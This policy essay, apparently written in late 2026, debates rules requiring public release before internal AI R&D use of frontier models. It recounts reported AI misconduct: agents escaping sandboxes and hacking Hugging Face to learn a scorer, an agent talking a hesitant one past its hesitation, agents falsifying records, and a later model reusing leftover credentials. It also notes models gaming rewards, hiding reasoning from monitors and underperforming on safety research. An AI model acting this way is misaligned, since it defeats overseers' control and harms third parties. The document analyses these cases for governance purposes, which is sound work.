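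Much of what public use revealed in 2026 was misuse. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists an Anthropic report of 10 September on how bad actors had repeatedly got past the company's safeguards, for purposes including cyberattacks, mass surveillance and work on biological weapons. Public use exposes weak safeguards, which helps a company fix its public product, but the company learns less about whether it can trust the model with internal research.

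A fault more relevant to AI R&D came up in November, when Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. A company would want to know that before giving the model such work. The finding shows that outsiders can discuss such a fault once they know about it, but it isn't evidence that ordinary customers would have discovered it.

Some faults also take longer than 90 days to become public. According to Millar, Google announced on 18 September that Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. A 90-day waiting period that started at the end of May would have ended in late August. Google may have known long before the announcement, though, and a rule could require companies to report such incidents sooner.

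### The Hugging Face incident

In the most serious documented case of 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The public never had access to the main model. OpenAI (2026) first described it as a pre-release model, then explained on 28 July that it was a research prototype the company had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was selling a version of Sol to customers by the time it published its full account in August.

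OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran in sandboxes and had fewer safeguards than customers' versions because the company wanted to measure their full abilities. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these unsolved tasks got past the barriers between sandboxes, reached the internet, and helped each other through an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

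Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and warn that those agents were often unreliable.

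The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had found those answers legitimately. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing on the test.

Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reported that OpenAI's employees did not know about the attack for several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem and later came to see misalignment as the cause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the incident as one of two reasons to slow down. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but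 more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also noted that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

The incident supports parts of Patel's argument. One agent hesitated because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as permission and continued. A model that strangers can persuade to misbehave may therefore also be dangerous inside a company, because other agents can persuade it too. OpenAI has since begun training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Premise 2 looks more plausible here than in the simple case of the weapon-seeking stranger.

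What the AI Futures Project fears about successors also happened on a small scale. In a separate test on 19 July, agents from a different internal model found credentials and code that the earlier agents had left in a shared storage system, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's technical report doesn't suggest that anyone left this material for a later model on purpose, but one model's misbehaviour made another's easier, even though nobody had trained the second model to continue it. OpenAI's training had a similar effect within a single model, because it sometimes rewarded agents that cheated or communicated without permission, and the worst of this behaviour became more common as training went on.

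On monitoring, the incident is mostly evidence against Patel's argument. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, and it already used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but it hadn't turned them on for these tests. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation with the benefit of hindsight. Even so, OpenAI's failure to use its monitors internally was more of a problem than whether they were strong enough for a public release.

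This doesn't seem to have been unique to OpenAI. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that in many cases companies have not deployed safeguards on internal use. If so, a model's good behaviour in public may depend partly on safeguards that the company then removes for internal use. A release-first rule would have to require companies to keep those safeguards during AI R&D, because otherwise public use would test a different system from the one their researchers use.

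Agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found small, successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Still, a customer seeking a bioweapon could not have edited the transcript, so a misaligned model may be harder to catch than a malicious user.

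A release-first rule wouldn't have prohibited the test that went wrong, because even the strict form would need an exception for testing. The narrow form would have kept this prototype out of AI R&D permanently, because OpenAI never meant to release it. A small number of employees did use it for internal research. But the misbehaviour began during training in May, before any such rule would take effect.

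OpenAI's evidence suggests that if the prototype had been released first, customers would have seen much less of the fault than appeared in the test. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on these tasks. Other safeguards would have blocked many of the requests. Some agents in the test could also reason for far longer than any customer's agents could, and the longer they reasoned, the more likely they were to join the message board.

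Even a hundredfold reduction could leave many cases, because the public is so large. METR says the test launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of them. A hundredth of that is at most a few in 10,000, and even one in 10,000 would mean 100 cases in every million tasks. Customers rarely ask for anything like these tasks, though, so the true rate would probably have been far lower. The agents of unrelated customers also wouldn't normally share a storage system where they could find each other.

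Customers seem much more likely to have noticed milder warning signs than to have discovered that hundreds of agents could organise a break-in. The prototype had learned to cheat on hard tasks and to look for ways around its restrictions, and customers who gave it long programming jobs might well have caught it doing both. They could have reported this before the attack if OpenAI had released the model early enough.

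OpenAI already had better evidence than that. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, and they advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, the company repaired the affected system and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. According to *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, OpenAI had also been worried enough about an earlier internal model to take it offline for months. So the company could find misalignment without the public's help, but it didn't always understand what it had found or act on it.

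Outsiders did help in one way, because Hugging Face noticed the break-in and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. But Hugging Face was the victim, not a customer trying out a new release. Sol, the model that OpenAI did prepare for customers, also took part in the attack when OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards.

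## The developers' case for testing privately and holding models back

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have replied to Patel or Brinton by early December. The companies usually give staff a model weeks or months before customers get it. The best guide to their case for doing so is therefore what they have done with their own models and the reasons they gave at the time. Most of those reasons concern misuse, meaning people using a model to do harm. Many of the reasons are compatible with the narrow form of the rule.

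### Testing while few people are exposed

While only staff have access to a new model, the company can learn within a day that the model has deleted someone's files or given dangerous advice, and can switch it off before many people encounter the fault. A public release leaves much less time for this. Anthropic released Fable 5 on a Tuesday and, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people by that Friday.

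A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable that same evening. But it can't take back what people have already got from the model. A criminal who has used it to write a working attack still has the attack, and a rival that has trained its own model on the outputs still has that model.

Having few users doesn't limit the harm a model does on its own, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The small number of users is therefore a good argument for private testing when the risk is misuse or ordinary faults, but a rather weak one when the risk is misalignment.

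Companies also need to work on the model itself to make it safe to sell. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes its weights, and testers have to try jailbreaks (tricks for getting past refusals) on that particular model to find out which ones work. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of requests. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip.

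GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, needed more work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) says Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model gets that rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

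OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. On the company's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, in a simulation with tempting ways to cheat. Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI couldn't have made or measured these improvements without running Astra internally for some time. However, the results come from OpenAI's own simulations, and they are weaker evidence of safe behaviour if Astra can recognise a simulation.

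A company can do part of this work on a different model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it planned to try its new safeguards first on an upcoming, less risky Claude Opus model (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Using another model this way can shorten the private period but probably can't eliminate it.

The need to build safeguards is a decisive objection only to a strict rule with no exception for safety work, and such exceptions are fairly easy to write. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum period, perhaps 10 days at first, in which a company may use a new checkpoint only for safety testing. The period starts when the company files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor. Further training of the checkpoint doesn't count as using it, and in an emergency the auditor can allow early use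 of one named checkpoint. A strict release-first rule could adopt the same exceptions. The narrow form of the rule hardly needs them, because building safeguards for a model doesn't normally involve using it to develop a more capable one.

### How Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after its staff first had access to a version of it, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tools had tested five million times without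 detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free usage. The programmer Simon Willison, who wasn't among the partners, thought the security risks were credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

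By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found with the model in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

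Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain them. The table shows what happened to the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
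| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports went out unchecked at the maintainers' request, so each row isn't strictly a subset of the one above. About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but maintainers had patched only 14 percent of those Anthropic had reported. That figure is low partly because it was early, as the industry's convention allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Serious flaws also took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

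These figures are the best argument for the delay, because an attacker with the same model could have found many of the same flaws while most were still unfixed. But the figures also suggest that a head start of a few months isn't enough to fix everything, since defenders were finding flaws faster than they could fix them.

Anthropic said it was waiting because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and potentially causing severe harm. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) again said that the company had yet to develop them. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). The safeguards were presumably almost ready on 2 June, since Anthropic could hardly have developed them in a week and had doubled the number of people working on them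 in the month before the launch. The 2 June statement was therefore either very cautious or slightly out of date.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model. Fable adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic has kept this arrangement for later versions, and the public loses little from it outside cybersecurity and biology. On one test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2.

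The case for long delays weakens once a company can reliably block a model's most dangerous abilities. It can then give defenders the full version and the public a restricted one on the same day, as Anthropic did on 9 June.

### What the delay cost

Anthropic first used Mythos internally fifteen weeks before it released Fable. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos for most of the second half of that time, and Anthropic announced about 150 more in the last week. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so the limited release reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

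The others had to use weaker models, which were still quite useful. In three weeks, businesses used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, 28 times the number that maintainers had patched from Anthropic's open-source reports. The comparison favors the weaker model, because the 2,100 include flaws of any severity and the businesses were fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Still, it suggests that wide access to a good model can sometimes help defenders more than limited access to the best one. Customers also went without Mythos for ordinary programming and research, and that loss is harder to estimate.

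*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. Its author, writing in a personal capacity, considers the risk of a global catastrophe from models at that level quite low. The author accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but thinks the effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, because gradual releases teach people what models can do and let more defenders use them. In the longer term, the worst misuse may involve technologies that future superintelligences invent. If so, how well society has adapted to AI in general will matter more than whether defenders got a few extra months to patch software.

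The author also considers the opposite strategy, in which companies keep their internal models well ahead of their public ones so that defenders always have better models than attackers. This might be the best way to limit misuse for a while. But companies would need discipline and would lose a lot of revenue, and if the public models later improved suddenly, society might be less prepared than if they had improved gradually.

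Anthropic and the post's author seem partly concerned with different scales of harm. A wave of attacks on hospitals and banks could be terrible without being a global catastrophe. Releasing Mythos in March without Fable's safeguards would probably have been a mistake, since few of the reported open-source flaws had patches even by late May. The author's more convincing complaint is that Anthropic's staff kept using the model while everyone else waited.

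The narrow form addresses that complaint without ending the head start. Anthropic could have run Project Glasswing just as it did while keeping Mythos out of AI R&D, because Mozilla's fixes to Firefox don't depend on Anthropic using the model to speed up its own training code. The strict form restricts only the developer's internal use, so it could also allow the project, but Anthropic would have needed an exception to scan open-source code itself.

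The narrow form could still give companies a reason to shorten defenders' head start. At present, a company that holds a model back for an extra week loses revenue and some goodwill. Under Brinton's or Patel's rule, it would also lose a week of research with its best model, so a company worried about its rivals might give defenders less time. A law could count some of the time in limited release towards Patel's 90 days, but companies would then have less reason to move on to a public release.

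A company can delay only its own models. OpenAI reported in June that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much output. Sol was available to the public by 9 July, about thirteen weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Even if Anthropic had never released Fable, defenders would have had only about three months before customers could buy a model of roughly similar ability, with its own safeguards.

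### What is at stake if safeguards fail

A British government test gives some idea of what people could do with a recent model if its safeguards failed completely. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The institute hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. As recently as April, Mythos Preview became the first model to get through the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

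According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, a criminal could afford to try to hack many companies.

The conditions favoured the models because no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The institute had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so we can't infer from the results what an ordinary customer could do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

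Patel and Brinton don't propose releasing models without safeguards. The test matters because it indicates how much depends on those safeguards. Suppose an attacker could make independent attempts to get past Astra's refusals, each with the 8.5 percent chance of success that OpenAI's figure implies. The chance that at least one of ten attempts works would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 percent.

Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who gets past the refusals still faces classifiers and account reviews. OpenAI also restricts Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to approved users. But the calculation illustrates why a company might want to keep testing for weeks after its refusal rate looks high.

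All this is a reason to delay public release, but it doesn't directly bear on what the company's researchers may do with the model in the meantime. It therefore counts against the narrow form of the rule only if the rule would pressure a company into releasing the model before the safeguards are ready.

### Biological misuse

A head start works well in cybersecurity because defenders can use the same model as attackers to find a flaw and then patch it. Biology has no close equivalent to a patch. A model that helps somebody design a dangerous pathogen might help others design a vaccine, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. A few months of limited release would probably help defenders much less in biology, and nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread.

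Refusals may work better in biology than in cybersecurity. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that biology probably favours attackers more, but that companies can more easily reduce the risk through refusals without hurting defenders. A programmer who asks a model to find the flaws in some code might want to fix it or attack it. Far fewer people have a legitimate need for help with dangerous pathogens, and a company can vet them individually. Anthropic already offers Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists as well as security teams.

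Refusals can still block harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives, so the original safeguards must have blocked a fair number of legitimate requests.

Holding back only the most capable model may also give little protection. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, a common task in drug research, the restricted model Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent, and the public model Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent with its safeguards off. These scores suggest that a public model can have nearly the same underlying ability as a restricted one. If so, safety depends mostly on the safeguards. The test doesn't measure the risk of biological weapons, however.

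The developers' best argument about biology is therefore that a company should finish the safeguards before any public release, however long that takes, and may need to restrict some abilities permanently. Patel's rule allows this because it sets no deadline for release.

### Models that may never be safe to release

Some of the companies' employees doubt that any safeguards will be good enough for future models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) gives two main technical reasons. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. More capable models are better at gaming those rewards, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. The second is that models are becoming harder to monitor, because the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors.

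Some of Mills's sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources were anonymous, and about two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are in companies of this size.

Both technical reasons concern misalignment more than misuse. A model that games its rewards and hides its reasoning is at least as worrying when it does AI R&D as when it talks to customers. If the employees are right about why these models are unsafe to release, Patel's conclusion holds for them, and the counterexample of a well-behaved model that strangers can trick doesn't apply.

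An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. The spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic's reply comes close to accepting Patel's starting point, but neither reply makes clear whether the company would use a model it couldn't release to build the next one.

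A release-first rule would permanently keep a model that is too dangerous to release out of AI R&D. Developers would lose what might be their best research tool, possibly because of a danger that arises only with malicious customers. Proponents see this restriction as a merit of the rule. A company would also have much less reason to train a model it did not expect to be able to release, which might satisfy some of the employees who want training to stop.

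Mills describes another possibility, in which companies keep the frontier models to themselves but offer outsiders access through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. It isn't clear that this would count as a public release. Customers who could ask a mathematics product only about mathematics would have little chance of discovering how the underlying model behaves as a software engineer or a researcher.

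The strict form would also forbid a company from using an unreleasable model for work that has nothing to do with building AI. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an unreleased Claude model, solving a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. A strict rule that exempted only safety work would have prohibited this use until Anthropic released the model. The narrow form would have allowed it, since proving the hypothesis doesn't make the next model more capable. Losing such work is a serious objection to the strict form.

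### When a government blocks the release

A company may also be ready to release a model but not be allowed to, as happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026.

The 12 June order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make the model identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

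The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known time the US had used its export control powers this way. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. But the company also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

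Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to give the model only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first pre-emptive request of its kind. Quartz (2026) reported that there would be 20 partners and that officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But according to Tom's Hardware, sources said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model publicly without approval.

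OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the norm because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The government lifted the restrictions in early July after its own tests, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Altman later said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If those changes made the model safer, the episode is some evidence for testing privately before release.

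With a release-first rule, both interventions would also have limited research. Under Brinton's rule, OpenAI would have had to wait until the public release around 9 July to use GPT-5.6 for AI R&D, almost two weeks after the limited release. Under Patel's rule, the 90 days for Fable would have run from 9 June to 7 September, or to about 26 September if the 19 days offline didn't count. Voluntary tests could add to such delays. Fortune (2026) reported that a June executive order directed agencies to set up a framework for companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release.

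A permanent block on release would be a bigger problem, and it would affect the narrow form of the rule as much as the strict one. Anthropic complained that the standard the government applied to Fable would essentially halt all new releases if applied to every company. Under a release-first rule, the same standard would also keep every new model out of AI R&D. An official trying to restrict one product could unintentionally stop much of a company's research.

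Exempting models whose release the government has blocked would let a company build its next model with one that the government considered too dangerous for customers, which is what Patel wants to prevent. Somebody would also have to decide whether a partly blocked model counts as publicly released. The order against Fable applied only to foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. If it had been able to, Americans could have kept using Fable.

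Whether a company should be allowed to keep using a blocked model internally probably depends on why the government blocked it. The stated worry about Fable, as Anthropic understood it, was that users could trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, which is little evidence about whether it would sabotage AI research. Evidence that a model was deceiving its developers would be a reason to stop both its release and its internal use. The order of 12 June restricted some internal use because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but their nationality has no obvious connection to the risks of AI R&D. A law could instead require the agency that blocks a release to assess the risks of internal use separately and decide whether the company may use the model for AI R&D.

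## The case for regulating internal use without requiring release

If a law requires a separate assessment of internal use, it may not need to mention release. Amodei and the sponsors of a new California bill take roughly this view. They agree with Patel that using a model to build its successor can be dangerous, but they would regulate that use directly, through risk assessments, outside evaluators, waiting periods and limits on computing power. The company could still choose when to release the model, or whether to release it at all.

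### What current laws require

Some rules already cover internal use, though lightly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. According to Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), these risks include those "resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

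New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, is similar too. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, all three sets of rules require developers to plan for the risks of internal use, carry out those plans, and report on their safeguards and any remaining risk.

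| Rules | Required for internal use | Required only at release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A public plan that covers internal use, and regular summaries of risk assessments for the state | A public report on the model, with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments |
| RAISE Act | A plan and risk reports | A public report on the model |
| EU Code of Practice | A plan and risk reports | A report on the model for the EU's AI Office, before the model goes on the market |

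SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so use by a company's own staff doesn't trigger the public report that deployment requires. If a company never released a model, the state would get a summary of the model's risks, but the public might learn nothing about it.

Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use is unsettled. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, and Apollo Research argues that this could include a system that only the company's own staff use. But for general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market, so a company might argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it never sells. Apollo Research finds this argument unpersuasive because the company has to build a model into a system with tools and permissions before staff can do much with it, and one of the Act's explanatory recitals treats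 a model inside such a system as already on the market.

The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Apollo Research interprets this exemption as excluding research aimed at a product, which would rule out a model that helps build the next commercial Claude. But the European Commission could interpret it more broadly. The Act also exempts testing before a model goes into service, and it isn't clear where that testing ends. An American company might avoid the Act altogether if it kept both the model and its outputs out of the EU.

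None of these rules sets a waiting period or specifies how safe a model must be before staff may use it. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own plan, but the company decides in that plan how much risk is acceptable.

Duties that begin at release give companies a reason to keep models internal, but the required reports are a weak reason on their own, because writing one costs almost nothing compared with the revenue from a frontier model. In 2026, other consequences of release were stronger reasons. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable within days, and officials approved the first GPT-5.6 customers one by one. The White House later sent the leading developers a draft framework for testing new models. The framework was officially voluntary, but Mowshowitz considers it mandatory in practice (*AI #179 Part 2*). A company could avoid much of this by not releasing its model.

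Companies have more reason to keep a model internal as its value for research grows relative to its value as a product. A release-first rule would reverse this incentive, because a company that held a model back couldn't use it for research either. Applying the same duties to internal use and release would only remove the incentive. That may be enough for someone who worries mainly about dangerous research and doesn't mind whether the public gets the model.

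Companies can also face lawsuits when their internal use of a model harms outsiders. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, claiming that the company didn't adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. OpenAI had never released the main model involved. Amodei wants to preserve this kind of liability. He adds, in a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that liability alone can't ensure safety. It would do little about a model that sabotaged its successor, because people might not discover the sabotage until much later.

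### Risk assessment before internal use

Amodei notes in his November essay that Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for models that companies sell. He now wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or deploy one internally. Under the proposal, companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the most sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators, Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

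Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for biological and cybersecurity dangers and for the risk that people lose control of them. Auditors would also simulate cyberattacks to check how well a company protects its models' weights, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026).

These checks would cover some risks that a release-first rule would miss. An assessment at the start of training can check whether the company is able to contain the model it is about to make, while a release-first rule takes effect only once the model exists. Simulated attacks would also help protect unreleased models from theft, which a release-first rule would not do, because keeping a model out of AI R&D doesn't make its weights harder to steal.

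Public release, however, would produce evidence that the company doesn't control. A company that assesses its own model chooses the tests, and it may face few consequences if it wrongly concludes that the model is safe. If it has to release the model first, customers and journalists can check that conclusion, and people the model harms can sue. Licensed testers would put similar pressure on the company, but they would be few and have limited time.

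### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei also wants the law to require frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with "roughly employee-like access" who check the company's safety practices. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them internal data.

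California may make this compulsory. AB 1, a bill Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December, would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement to SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly endorses the bill and says it would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

Evaluators can observe things that customers can't, such as how a model behaves when it designs an experiment or prepares training data. They are therefore much better placed to catch a model that serves customers honestly but sabotages research, which is the kind of misalignment that public release is least likely to expose. They could also study a model's research abilities without giving those abilities to a rival.

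But the evaluators need influence as well as access. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and the company let the tests continue. An evaluator might have objected, but the company could have ignored the objection. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions.

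Apollo Research wants evaluators to test a company's specific safety claims and publish the results. For example, if a company claims that its monitors would notice a model tampering with training data, an evaluator could plant altered data and see whether the monitors notice it. This would test the claim more directly than months of ordinary public use.

A release-first rule would still test models on a wider variety of tasks, because even a few dozen excellent evaluators can't think of everything that millions of customers will ask a model to do. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for months may also become too sympathetic to them, or avoid criticism for fear of losing future access. But if the main worry is what a model does during AI R&D, good evaluators are probably a better safeguard than public release.

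### Government power to block internal use

Anthropic seems to have broadened its view of what governments should be able to block during 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for government power to stop or discourage companies from deploying models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. In November, Amodei explicitly included internal training and deployment in that power. He also wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", presumably thinking partly of the June order against Fable.

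This power would be more selective than a release-first rule. The government could keep a deceptive model out of AI R&D, but let a company use internally, without releasing, a model whose only fault was that strangers could trick it. The government could also act on new evidence, whereas under Patel's rule a model that passed its 90 days without trouble could stay in use for AI R&D even if researchers later found that it had been sabotaging experiments.

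However, a company could use a new model until the government intervened, and officials might take months to understand the danger. Anthropic's staff had Mythos for fifteen weeks before Fable came out, so a slow investigation could easily have ended after the model had done much of its work. A release-first rule avoids this problem because a company can't use a model for AI R&D until it has released it.

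Requiring approval at certain capability levels would also put the burden of proof on the company. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something like this a few hours after Amodei published his essay. In a passage that Deutscher quotes, they wrote that progress beyond each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Amodei similarly wants the government to block models that reach certain thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security.

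Capability thresholds could keep a dangerous model from being used for AI R&D without requiring its public release first. But someone would have to decide which safeguards are sufficient, and companies would have a strong incentive to dispute that decision. It is usually much easier to establish whether a company has released a model.

### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's 14 days

The waiting period is Amodei's closest proposal to a release-first rule. It would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a minor update presumably wouldn't trigger it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Amodei calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

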